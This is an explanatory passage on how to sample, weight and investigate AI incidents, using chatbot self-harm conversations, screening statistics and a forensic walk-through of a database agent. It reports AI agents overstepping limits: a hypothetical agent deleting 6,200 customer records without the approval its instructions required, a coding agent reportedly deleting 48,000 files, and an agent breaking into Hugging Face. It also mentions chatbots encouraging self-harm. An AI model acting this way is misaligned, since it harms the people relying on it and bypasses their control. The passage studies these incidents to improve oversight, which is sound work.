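All three definitions include indirect harm, and the Commission gives the example of an AI system that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. The definitions differ more over misuse. Under the AI Incident Database's definition, cloning a voice to defraud a pensioner is an incident even if the cloning tool worked perfectly. The Commission would count indirect harm only when people use the system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

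The criteria used by the Commission and the AI Incident Database both include whether the harm would have happened without the AI. This is a poor test for admitting cases to a sample, because investigators often can't answer it until they have finished investigating. If a man dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, his death may have had other sufficient causes. If a study admitted only cases where the chatbot clearly made the difference, investigators would have to answer the study's main question before they began. A study should instead admit cases based on what investigators can observe at the outset, such as what the chatbot wrote, and leave the cause to the investigation. CISS likewise admits crashes based on the damage, whatever caused it.

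Repeated failures are the hardest to count, and Sidhu and colleagues list them among the field's open problems. For example, a credit model might wrongly refuse 5,000 people from certain neighbourhoods. Under the Commission's draft, a single wrongful refusal would probably be too small to report as a breach of fundamental rights, but the whole pattern would qualify. The AI Incident Database might record one ongoing incident, while a researcher interested in the applicants would count 5,000. If the only source was a statistical study that identified no particular decisions, the database's editors would file an "issue" rather than an incident.

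Legal definitions can disagree on whether an event counts as an AI incident, even when it is well documented. The Hugging Face hack fell outside California's law. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable under the EU Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

### Fixing the unit of study

Mengesha and colleagues propose a template, called SORT, that requires researchers to settle these matters before counting anything. Its four parts are the *subject* at risk, the *opportunity* that exposes the subject to harm, the *risk event* to count, and the *timeframe*. Together they form the question "among [subjects] that [opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?"

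The first example below is the question Mengesha and colleagues asked about chatbots and self-harm. The second applies the template to the database agent.

| | Chatbot and self-harm | Agent and customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and chatbots | Customer accounts that use the agent |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The agent has permission to change or delete live data |
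| Risk event | The chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them | The agent tries to change or delete data without authorisation |
| Timeframe | One calendar year | One calendar month, by the date of the command |

A study of chatbot conversations about suicide can sample either conversations or users. If it samples conversations at random, someone who has fifty such conversations a year is fifty times as likely to be included as someone who has one. That suits a study of how well chatbots reply. A study of what happens to the people should sample users, and might count those who received at least one harmful reply during the year.

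The risk event also needs a written standard, because "fails to discourage" is open to interpretation. When OpenAI had clinicians grade chatbot replies in sensitive conversations in 2025, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Before sampling begins, two people should grade the same trial cases, compare their grades and rewrite the standard wherever they disagree.

With the agent, the main difficulty is deciding when one event ends and another begins. A reasonable rule would count all unauthorised commands in one customer's account on one day as a single event. If a faulty update makes the agent delete data at 40 customers, investigators would record 40 events, link them by their shared cause, and could report both the 40 events and the one fault. Recording the events separately is useful because the same command may ruin a customer without backups but only annoy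 one that has them.

The team must also decide how long to wait for harm to appear. A customer notices a missing database table within minutes but may not discover altered prices until the next audit. If the team closes its list at the end of each month, it will miss cases discovered later. It could instead assign each event to the month the command was run and accept late discoveries for another 90 days.

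Mengesha and colleagues take a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that a question is too narrow. Their example is a question about teenagers who die by suicide with a language model's assistance. Few recorded incidents would match it fully, but many would match in part, such as cases of adults or of teenagers who survived an attempt.

The team should define the opportunity for an incident as something it can count, or it will have incidents but no measure of exposure. Attackers don't announce whom they target, and their failed attempts go unreported, so for voice-clone fraud Mengesha and colleagues had to use the whole population at risk, which they call a rather weak denominator. By contrast, an AI agent's provider should know exactly how many accounts gave the agent permission to delete data.

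### Where the cases could come from

With the question fixed, investigators need a sampling frame. The table compares the main candidates.

| Frame | What it mostly misses | Who controls it | How soon evidence decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Models people run on their own computers; harm after the conversation ends | The AI company | Weeks to months, sooner if the user deletes the record |
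| Deployers' records | Private use; failures the organisation never notices | Each hospital, bank or other business | Weeks for detailed system logs; years for formal decisions |
| Hospital files | Harm that needs no treatment; any role of AI that staff didn't ask about | Hospitals | Medical records last years, but the chat may be gone |
| Police files | Lawful harm; crimes that victims don't report | Police forces | Files last years, but devices may go back to owners within months |
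| Court files | People who can't afford to sue; disputes settled privately | Courts, with some files sealed | Slowly once a case begins, but it may begin years after the harm |
| Complaint files | People who don't know that AI was involved or where to complain | Regulators, consumer bodies and companies | Months; often only the complainant's account exists |
| Insurance claims | Uninsured people, excluded risks and losses below the deductible | Insurers | Slowly, because the claimant has to prove the loss |
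| Surveys and panels | The dead, young children, and people harmed by someone else's use of AI | The research team | Memory fades within weeks; chats may survive on the user's account |

The frames in the middle of the table start from a harm, and somebody then has to discover that AI played a part. A doctor who treats an overdose has no reason to ask about chatbots. Even an expert victim may not know whose model was involved. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI revealed only five days later that agents running on its models had done it (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). A case file based on the first disclosure alone would probably not have named the model's developer.

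Provider logs have the opposite weakness, because they record what the AI did but seldom what happened next. For example, a log may contain the request for a fake nude image of a classmate but not how the image affected the classmate. This gap is probably large, since Li and colleagues found that most of their 499 incidents harmed people who hadn't interacted with the system. Those incidents came from public databases, so the true share could differ, but a panel of only users would leave out many victims.

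Surveys are the only frame on the list that doesn't depend on an institution noticing the incident. They already provide useful figures on exposure. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. Detecting rare harms, though, requires a very large panel. If 0.15% of users discuss suicidal plans with a chatbot in a given week, as OpenAI has estimated for ChatGPT, a panel of 10,000 users would include about 15 of them. If 8% of those received a harmful reply, the panel would yield about one case a week, provided the person was willing to talk about it.

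### A substitute for police records

Police reports are useful to crash researchers because they cover a whole territory, record the severity of each crash before sampling begins, and are written by officers with no stake in whether a particular car model looks safe.

Provider logs are the closest substitute, but only for harms that occur within a conversation or an agent's session. They belong to the company whose product is under study, which decides what to keep and how to label it. They also record use, whereas a police file records crashes, so someone must first find the harmful cases among an immense number of harmless ones. To trust a total from such a log, an outside team would need to check that it was complete, for instance by holding test conversations of its own and seeing whether they turned up. (Whether the law would let outsiders in is a separate matter.)

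Other types of harm need different sampling frames. A bank's decision records would suit a study of lending far better than the model developer's logs, because they list every applicant the model refused, including those who never suspected a model was involved. For fraud with cloned voices, police and complaint files are probably the best frame available, although they miss victims who are too embarrassed to come forward. It seems unlikely that any single frame will ever work for AI incidents in general as police reports do for crashes, so a programme of investigations would have to define a population for each type of harm and choose a frame to match.

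### Studies that have sampled real use

AI companies have used their logs to estimate how common certain kinds of conversation are. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. At the December 2025 level of about 850 million weekly users, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week.

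OpenAI cautioned that such rare events are hard to measure. If its detection method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, two thirds of that 0.15% would be false alarms.

Mengesha and colleagues used this figure to estimate that there were 4 million harmful conversations in 2025. They took 0.15% of the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot each week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then multiplied by the share of undesired replies, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

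This calculation shows why the unit of study matters. The 0.15% is a share of users per week, so the 12 million "conversations" for 2025 are user-weeks. They could represent 12 million people who each had one bad week, or about 230,000 people who were in distress all year. OpenAI also measured the undesired replies on conversations it described as challenging. If ordinary conversations about suicide are easier to handle, the true number of harmful replies was lower than calculated.

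Some of Anthropic's published studies directly sample conversations with its chatbot, Claude. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations from free and paid personal accounts. Automated tools classified them so that researchers didn't have to read individual chats. About 131,000 conversations, or 2.9%, were mainly emotional or personal, such as requests for counselling or company. This measures exposure rather than incidents, since most such conversations presumably do no harm.

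A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), came closer to measuring harm. It used a similar method on 1.5 million Claude conversations to look for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, or about 1,150 in the sample. These are counts of potential distortion, since the researchers could learn what a user did afterwards only if the user came back and mentioned it.

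These studies have far larger samples than any crash investigation, but they did not investigate individual cases in depth. None interviewed the users or their families, obtained medical records, or established whether a harmful reply had changed what anyone did. Each also covers one company's product and relies on that company's classifiers. They do show that a provider can find rare conversations of a defined type in its logs, which is the first step in building a sampling frame.

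### Estimating what two lists miss

No frame is complete, but comparing two of them can suggest how much both have missed. This is the capture-recapture method that researchers used for crash victims in Bamako. Suppose a regulator's complaint files contain 200 incidents of some type, an insurer's files contain 150, and 10 incidents are in both. The complaint files hold 1 in 15 of the insurer's cases, which suggests 15 × 200 = 3,000 incidents in total. In general,

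estimated total = first list × second list / number in both

The two lists contain 340 different incidents, so about 2,660 would be in neither. The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. If chance had produced 5 shared cases instead of 10, the estimate would be 6,000, and with 15 it would be 2,000. Missed matches inflate the estimate, as they would have in Bamako, and they are likely if the regulator's file lists the victim's name and the insurer's lists only the employer's.

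The method assumes that the two lists are independent, which will often be untrue of AI incidents because a dramatic injury attracts complaints, claims and journalists. Suppose there are really 4,500 incidents, 1,500 of them conspicuous and 3,000 quiet.

| | True number | In complaint files | In insurance files | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 1,500 | 150 | 90 | 9 |
| Quiet | 3,000 | 50 | 60 | 1 |
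| **All** | **4,500** | **200** | **150** | **10** |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would again estimate 3,000 and miss a third of the incidents. Nine of the ten shared cases are conspicuous, so the overlap mostly reflects how well the lists cover conspicuous incidents, and the formula wrongly applies that coverage rate to the quiet ones. Estimating each group separately gives the right total here, 1,500 conspicuous incidents plus 3,000 quiet ones. But the estimate for quiet incidents rests on a single shared case, and researchers can separate the groups only if they know what makes an incident conspicuous.

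Comparing two lists is even less useful when they share sources. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on many of the same news articles, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, so a large overlap between them would be little evidence of how complete they are. A better pair would be a provider's flagged conversations and a survey of its users, matched with the users' consent, because people can answer a survey whether or not a classifier noticed anything. Even this pair can't account for harms that neither source could record, such as harm to a pensioner who has never used a chatbot and doesn't realise that the voice on the phone was a machine.

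## Drawing and weighting a sample of AI incidents

A provider's log is the closest substitute for police records in studying AI incidents, but nearly every conversation in it is harmless. If about 3 in 1,000 do harm, reviewers who read 3,000 at random will find about nine, and probably none of the worst. *Two-phase sampling* makes better use of their time. An inexpensive automatic screen first sorts every conversation, then reviewers read random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged ones. According to *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation*, this can be worthwhile when the accurate method (here, human review) costs far more than the imperfect one (the screen).

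### One month of conversations

Suppose a provider has 10 million conversations in a month, and its screen flags 100,000 as possibly harmful. Reviewers read a random 3,000 of these and confirm that 900 were harmful by the study's written standard, 30 of them severely. They also read a random 3,000 of the unflagged conversations and find one that was harmful, though not severely.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
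|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Checked by reviewers | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Confirmed as harmful | 900 | 1 |
| Conversations that each checked one represents | 33.3 | 3,300 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 30,000 | 3,300 |
| 95% interval | 28,400 to 31,600 | 80 to 18,400 |

The best estimate is 33,300 harmful conversations, of which the screen caught 90%. The reviewers know the number of flagged harmful conversations to within about 5%, but the number the screen missed could be anywhere from 80 to 18,400, so the screen may have caught nearly all harmful conversations or only 62% of them.

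Reading more flagged conversations would hardly help. If the reviewers read all 100,000 and confirmed exactly 30,000, the total could still be anywhere from about 30,100 to 48,400. A team that never looked at unflagged conversations would report 30,000 with a narrow interval and could not detect the problem from its data.

Researchers who survey dementia have the same difficulty, because they often give everyone a short memory test and send only those who do badly to a doctor. *Reliability of Nationwide Prevalence Estimates of Dementia* (Chaimowicz and Burdorf, 2015) reviewed such surveys in Brazil. The better ones found dementia in 5.1% to 8.3% of people aged 65 and over. Adjusting for the accuracy of the screening test raised the best estimates to between 15.2% and 16.3%.

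More than half of one adjusted figure also comes from an assumption about people who passed the test, because nobody examined them. In a survey in Catanduva, 14.1% of people failed the test, and doctors confirmed dementia in 54% of those they examined. Applying that rate to everyone who failed gives 7.6% of the population. Chaimowicz and Burdorf assumed that 10% of those who passed also had dementia, which adds 8.6 percentage points and brings the total to 16%. Two other surveys examined random samples of people who had passed and found dementia in 3.3% and 3.8%. With those rates, the Catanduva total would be between 10% and 11%.

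AI companies' own studies can have this weakness too. Sharma and colleagues used a screen to filter Claude conversations before classifying whether they might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They tested the screen by running their full classifiers on 5,000 conversations, including those it would have removed. It removed 78.4% of all conversations, and 12% of those that the full classifiers rated as moderate or severe on at least one measure. This check is useful, but users had left feedback on these 5,000 conversations, so the screen could miss more or less in ordinary traffic.

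### When reviewers find nothing

If the reviewers had found no harmful conversations among the 3,000 unflagged ones, they would have estimated that the screen missed none, but it could still have missed some. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged conversations were harmful, a random sample of 3,000 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power of 3,000). Finding none would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 1 in 1,000, so as many as 9,900 harmful conversations could remain.

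A handy rule is that if reviewers find none in *n* random checks, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

The study is already in this position with severe harm, because the one missed conversation wasn't severe. The 30 severe conversations among those flagged imply about 1,000 in the month, but there could be up to 9,900 more among the unflagged ones, so the reviewers can't say whether the screen catches most severe conversations. To show that it missed fewer than 100, they would have to read 297,000 unflagged conversations and find no severe ones.

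*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports the same limit in medicine, based on simulations. When a study finds very few of the cases that a test missed, statistical corrections can't make up for the shortage, and the study needs a large enough random sample of people who tested negative.

The team could also concentrate on conversations that the screen almost flagged. Suppose 400,000 scored just below the threshold, and reviewers check 3,000 of these and find 21 harmful ones. That implies 2,800 misses, with an interval of roughly 1,700 to 4,300. This raises the lower limit on total misses a good deal, so it is much better evidence that the screen misses a substantial number. The provider can also use the result to decide where to move the threshold. The upper limit barely changes, because 9.5 million low-scoring conversations remain.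 If the reviewers check 3,000 of those and find none harmful, another 9,500 could still be harmful.

User complaints can help estimate how many harmful conversations the screen misses. If users complained about 40 conversations that reviewers confirmed as harmful, and the screen had flagged 30 of them, it may catch only 75% of harmful conversations, which would put the total at 40,000. This assumes that the harmful conversations people complain about are no easier for the screen to detect than the rest.

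Some rare failures are easier to measure in a laboratory. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) examines how often a model responds harmfully to a given prompt, and finds that for some prompts this happens only after 10,000 or more attempts. To reduce the number of attempts needed, the paper's method takes responses from a less safe model and reweights them to match the model under study. The method can show how likely a failure is for a given prompt, but not how often users send such prompts.

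### Choosing 100 cases to investigate

Reading a conversation takes minutes, but investigating a case in depth may take weeks, so the team can investigate only about 100 of the 900 confirmed cases. A random sample of 100 would include about three of the 30 severe cases, so the team takes all 30 and a random 70 of the other 870.

Each severe case keeps the weight of 33.3 that it had after the first phase. Each of the others also represents a share of the cases the team did not select, so its weight is 33.3 × 870/70, or 414.3. Together the 100 cases represent 1,000 severe conversations and 29,000 others.

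The unequal weights cost some precision. The weights add up to 30,000 and their squares to about 12.05 million, so the effective sample size, the square of the first figure divided by the second, is about 75. That is a reasonable price for having 30 severe cases instead of three. For a question about severe cases alone, all the weights are equal and the 30 are worth 30. (If several cases involve the same user, they are worth less than the formula suggests, because they partly repeat one another.)

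The 100 cases represent only the harmful conversations that the screen flagged. To describe all harmful conversations, the team has to add the one sampled case that the screen missed, with a weight of 3,300, which lowers the effective sample size to about 48. The team still knows as much about the flagged conversations as before, but a tenth of its answer to the broader question depends on one conversation.

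Suppose the investigators want to know how often the chatbot first refused a request and then gave in when the user repeated it. They find this in 18 of the 30 severe cases and 14 of the 70 others. After weighting, these cases represent 6,400 of the 30,000 flagged harmful conversations, or 21%. The estimate for all harmful conversations is 29% if the missed case follows the same pattern and 19% if it doesn't.

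### Capping the largest weight

The team could cap the largest weight, as CISS does. A cap at 3% of the total would reduce the missed case's weight from 3,300 to 999 and raise all the other weights by about 8%. The effective sample size would recover to 74, and the estimate would be 24% or 21%, depending on the missed case.

The cap achieves this large apparent improvement by treating 2,301 missed conversations as if they resembled the flagged ones. They may well differ, since something about them led the screen to miss them. If the chatbot gave in to repeated requests in all 3,300 missed conversations, the true figure would be 29% and the capped estimate would be about five percentage points too low. Adding more flagged conversations to the sample would not remove this error.

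Capping makes more sense when a large weight arises by chance in sampling and the case is otherwise ordinary. In this study, the large weight belongs to an entire group that the team knows almost nothing about. The team would do better to publish the 21% as a finding about flagged conversations and give a range for the missed ones. If the number of missed conversations is at its upper limit of 18,400, the share for all harmful conversations could be anywhere from 13% to 51%.

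If the team does cap weights, it should choose the cap before seeing the results and publish the estimates with and without it.

### How hard to favour the severe cases

The reviewers found just 30 severe cases, so the team can get more only by changing which flagged conversations it checks. Suppose the screen gives 10,000 of the 100,000 flagged conversations a high score, and these contain 600 of the 1,000 severe ones. The reviewers can treat high-scoring conversations as a separate stratum and check a larger share of them. The table shows the expected results for different ways of dividing 3,000 checks between the two strata.

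| High-scoring checked | Other flagged checked | Severe cases found | Weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,700 | 30 | 33.3 and 33.3 | 30 |
| 900 | 2,100 | 63 | 11.1 and 42.9 | 42 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 97 | 6.7 and 60 | 36 |
| 2,700 | 300 | 163 | 3.7 and 300 | 8 |

Moderately favouring high scores doubles the number of severe cases in the sample and makes the estimates more precise. Favouring them more strongly finds still more severe cases but makes the estimates worse, because the few sampled severe cases with low scores each have to represent many others. A team that mainly wants to learn how severe harm happens might still prefer the third row. The last row would be a poor choice for almost any estimate.

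Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has run a daily system on this principle for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). A risk score makes suspicious items more likely to enter the sample, but it is never used to decide whether an item is a violation, and every item has some chance of selection. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by number of views alone.

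Dobi and colleagues also simulated giving the score more influence over sampling. Sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with ignoring it. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as that, and the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the items sampled.

### Providers, weeks and model versions

Everything so far describes one provider in one month. To describe a whole market, a study has to sample providers too.

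A few providers are so large that leaving one out by chance would badly distort the estimate. For this reason, CISS selects some police jurisdictions with certainty. According to Zhang and colleagues, these include any with more than about 35% of the crashes of interest at their site. An AI study could take the three largest providers with certainty and draw six of the 30 smaller ones at random. Each of the six would represent five small providers, so a conversation with a weight of 3,300 at one of these six would have a weight of 16,500 in the whole market. The study would also need to use the same written standard and the same reviewers at every provider. Otherwise, a provider with a sensitive screen and strict reviewers would appear to do the most harm.

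The cases should also come from every week of the period. People use chatbots differently during exams, holidays and elections, and a single news story can prompt thousands of similar conversations. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1.5 million conversations, all from 12 to 19 December 2025. With that many conversations, chance errors are tiny, but we can't tell from them whether a week in March would look the same.

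Providers often replace their models, sometimes in the middle of a study. Suppose the invented provider releases a new version during the month. The old version accounts for 6 million conversations, of which 24,000 were flagged as harmful (4 per 1,000), and the new version for 4 million, of which 6,000 were flagged (1.5 per 1,000). The monthly average of 3 per 1,000 matches neither rate. The team should record the exact version used in each conversation, treat each version as a stratum, and sample enough conversations from both. It should do the same when the provider changes the system's instructions or safeguards without changing the model's name.

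Even then, a difference between versions may have another cause. In user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting conversations became more common, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around then, but the people who left feedback may also have changed, and the researchers are unsure of the cause.

A new screen can cause similar confusion. If the provider makes its screen more sensitive on the 15th, the number of flagged harmful conversations will rise even if the chatbot's behavior doesn't change. A study that also samples unflagged conversations can in principle correct for this, because the kinds of conversations that are newly flagged were previously among the unflagged. When Pinterest updates its risk score, it runs the old and new scores side by side and checks that they give the same estimate within the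 margin of error. In the simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a badly degraded score widened the interval by 63% but hardly biased the estimate.

Changes to the standard of harm are harder to correct for. HHS OIG found that 25% of Medicare patients suffered harm during hospital stays in October 2018, but warned that its methods and the patient population had changed too much for a direct comparison with its earlier study. If researchers revise the standard in an AI study, they should have reviewers regrade some of the old cases under the new one.

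### Errors by AI reviewers

Human reviewers can't read 297,000 conversations, so a team will probably want to use an AI model. Pinterest uses AI to label over a million items a day, about 100 times what its human reviewers could manage. But when harm is rare, most of the items that even a very accurate reviewer flags as harmful will be false alarms.

Suppose an AI reviewer reads 300,000 of the unflagged conversations, of which 100 are harmful. It correctly marks 90 of them, but also wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones, or about 300. Scaling up from the 390 marked conversations would give an estimate of about 12,900 harmful conversations missed by the screen, when the true number is 3,300.

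If the team knows the reviewer's error rates, it can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the correction gives (0.0013 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 1 in 3,000, which is right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for AI graders in general, with error rates estimated from cases whose correct answer is known. But the result is sensitive to small errors because it depends on a small difference between two small numbers. If the reviewer raised 1.2 false alarms per 1,000 but the team used 1, the corrected estimate would be about 5,500 instead of 3,300.

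Labels from several AI reviewers still need human checks, because models that agree may share a mistake. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that AI labels alone can't determine how common something is, and that assumptions about the labels' accuracy usually narrow it only to a range.

The correction also assumes that errors are equally common in all kinds of conversation. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found a case where they weren't, by comparing AI labels with those of human raters for 1.25 million comments on news articles. Among comments that the human raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 marked 12% of those without the word "you" as toxic, but 51% of those that used it four or more times. Comments deep in a thread more often address another person. Haiku's labels therefore showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of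 replies, while the human ratings showed it falling slightly.

The standard correction raised the false trend to 2.02 points per level, because it assumes the whole trend is real but weakened by random mistakes, and so scales it up. High overall agreement does little to prevent false trends. Yue and Vance proved that even a labeller that agreed almost perfectly with the human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.9) could produce any trend from a clear fall to a clear rise.

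They did not find this bias in conversations between people and chatbots. But an AI reviewer could easily have another bias that matters to an incident study, such as rating long or emotional conversations as more harmful than they are. Investigators can correct the AI's labels by having people label a random sample with known selection probabilities. In the news comments, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend.

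For the invented study, the simplest safeguard is to use the AI reviewer as a second screen. People would read all 390 conversations it flagged and confirm the 90 harmful ones. This would remove the false alarms but not the misses, so they would also need to read a random sample of the conversations it judged harmless. The 3/*n* limit applies to that sample too.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, and in this design a single mistake can change the estimate substantially. If the reviewer who found the one harmful unflagged conversation was wrong, the estimate falls by 3,300 incidents. A second person should check every positive that carries a large weight, as Pinterest's experts do when a result looks anomalous. The second person should also recheck some of the negatives, because correcting only false positives would bias the estimate downward.

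### When people refuse to take part

To find out what a conversation led to, investigators have to talk to the user or the family, and some will refuse. Suppose people agree to take part in 18 of the 30 severe cases and 50 of the 70 others. The team can then raise the weights of the remaining cases, as CISS does for lost crashes, from 33.3 to 55.6 for severe cases and from 414.3 to 580 for the others. This adjustment assumes that within each group the people who refused resemble those who agreed.

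People selected for in-depth investigation often don't take part. In one of the Brazilian dementia surveys, doctors examined only 60% of the people who had failed the screening test. According to Chaimowicz and Burdorf, those examined had done better on two of the tests than those who weren't, so the survey probably missed the worst cases. An AI study could also miss the worst cases, because a user may be in hospital, too ashamed to talk, or dead. It could miss the mildest cases too, if people who came to no harm see no reason to spend an afternoon with an investigator.

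The team can't know what the people who refused would have said, but it can calculate how much their answers could change the estimate. Suppose the harmful reply changed what the user did next in 9 of the 18 severe cases and 10 of the 50 others. The table shows the estimate under different assumptions about those who refused.

| Among refusers, the reply changed what the user did | Severe cases | Other cases | All flagged harmful conversations |
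|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 14% | 15% |
| Half as often as among participants | 40% | 17% | 18% |
| Equally often | 50% | 20% | 21% |
| Twice as often | 70% | 26% | 27% |
| Always | 70% | 43% | 44% |

The first and last rows are the limits of what is possible. The three middle rows are more plausible and put the estimate between 18% and 27%. Sampling error adds roughly another 11 points either way, because the 68 weighted participants give only about as much precision as 53 equally weighted cases. The team could safely say that most of these conversations did not change what the user did, unless nearly all the refusers were affected, but it could not tell whether the share that did was a fifth or a quarter.

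The team can use some evidence to narrow the choice between the rows. If the access rules allow, it can use the transcripts to check whether the conversations of users who refused were longer or more distressing than the others. It can also compare people who agreed at once with those who agreed only after several requests. If the reluctant participants were affected twice as often, the fourth row becomes more believable than the third.

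The same calculation works for a provider that declines to join the study, though with only a few providers the range will be much wider.

### How to spot an unrepresentative sample

Researchers who call their sample representative should state what it represents and how they selected the cases. They should also be able to give any case's chance of selection. If they can't, they have no basis for their weights, however many cases they have.

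Researchers may also have chosen cases for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-5 complied with the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. The company had picked conversations that were likely to go badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so we can't conclude that 9% of real replies on the subject fell short.

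A suspiciously precise total is another sign. When a screen has selected the cases, the interval for the total should usually be much wider than the interval for flagged cases alone. If the two are nearly the same, the researchers have either read a very large number of unflagged cases or assumed that the screen missed almost nothing. Researchers who found no severe harm should report how many cases they checked, so that readers can calculate how common it could still be.

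Readers also need to know how many of the sampled incidents a study could not investigate. A study that set out to investigate 100 incidents and reports on exactly 100 has probably replaced people who refused with others who were willing. CISS also replaces crashes it cannot investigate, but it reports how many there were. If a study reports only its completed investigations, readers can't tell whether it approached 110 people or 400.

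## Collecting the evidence and reconstructing one incident

Each case in a sample represents many others, so a mistake in reconstructing one incident also distorts the study's conclusions about incidents nobody investigated. The database agent from the earlier example can show what a careful reconstruction involves.

Suppose a garden supplies wholesaler uses an AI agent to maintain its customer records. A software vendor sells the agent, which runs on another company's language model. The wholesaler has given the agent a standing instruction to show a list and wait for approval before deleting anything. At 14:02 on 3 March, the office manager asks it to "tidy up the duplicate customers". By 14:07 it has deleted 6,200 records without showing a list. Only 2,100 were duplicates. The other 4,100 belonged to separate customers, such as branches of a chain that share a phone number. The wholesaler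 recovers 3,500 of these from an old backup and permanently loses the other 600.

A software developer reportedly had a similar incident. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes the alleged deletion by Claude Code, a coding agent, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the technical cause. Junctions are links that make one folder appear inside another, so an investigator would need to know how the folders were linked at the time to confirm this explanation.

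The vendor's screen flags the wholesaler's case on 4 March. By the time the study selects it on 12 March, some of the evidence is gone.

### What disappears first

The rule in conventional digital forensics is to collect the most short-lived evidence first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts this rule to AI with a list of nine layers of evidence, from the working memory of the chips that run a model to the data used to train it. The table groups these layers and adds evidence from people and organisations.

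| Evidence | How long it usually lasts | What it could show in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Session state, including the full text assembled for the model | Until the request ends, unless someone logs it | Whether the standing instruction reached the model |
| Runtime and tool logs | Hours to months | Which commands the agent ran, and when |
| Prompts and outputs | Often about a month | What the manager asked and what the agent replied |
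| Memories of the people involved | Fade within weeks | What the manager expected and noticed |
| System prompt, settings, and documents the agent could look up | Until someone edits them | Whether the agent had permission to delete records |
| Access to the same model version | Until the developer retires it | How often the model would do the same again |
| Organisational records, such as emails and backup reports | Years | Why the newest backup was so old |
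| Model weights and training data | Years, but only the developer has them | Why the model tended to act without asking |

The exact order depends on the product. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined what OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on a computer. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, but its transcripts, which include every tool call, stay on the disk even when the user deletes a session, because the software only renames the file. OpenClaw never stores the full text it sends to the model. An investigator who arrived nine days after an incident could list the agent's tool calls but only approximate the text the model received.

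Companies also set their own retention periods. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing for approved business customers. With a 30-day limit, the wholesaler's prompts would disappear on 2 April, three weeks after the study selected the case.

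The study can avoid most of these losses by having vendors copy the short-lived evidence for every case on the day their screens flag it. Once the sample is drawn, vendors can delete the copies for cases that weren't selected. Until then, they will hold sensitive data on many people whose cases nobody will investigate, so they should encrypt the copies, and the study should draw the sample quickly.

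Investigators can't copy evidence that nobody recorded. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the shortest-lived evidence survives only if logging was already switched on, while the most durable evidence, such as training data, usually stays with the developer. The wholesaler has access to the least evidence, even though it has the strongest reason to find out what happened.

### Matching evidence to possible explanations

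Ezell and colleagues divide the factors that contribute to incidents with AI agents into three groups. *System factors* come from how companies built the agent, including its training, its system prompt and the software around the model. *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, tools and information. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures by the agent to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. The word "cognitive" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

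For the wholesaler's case, the framework suggests several explanations to check.

| Possible explanation | Type of factor | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's software left out the standing instruction | System | The full text assembled for the model |
| A recent model update made the agent less likely to ask | System | Version records and access to both versions |
| The request didn't define "duplicate" | Contextual | The manager's prompt and any documents the agent consulted |
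| The agent had more permissions than it needed | Contextual | Settings as they stood on 3 March |
| The agent had the instruction and ignored it | Cognitive | The assembled text, the written reasoning and the commands |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the investigators will decide later how much each contributed. At this stage they need the list so that they collect evidence on every explanation, including ones the vendor would rather not consider.

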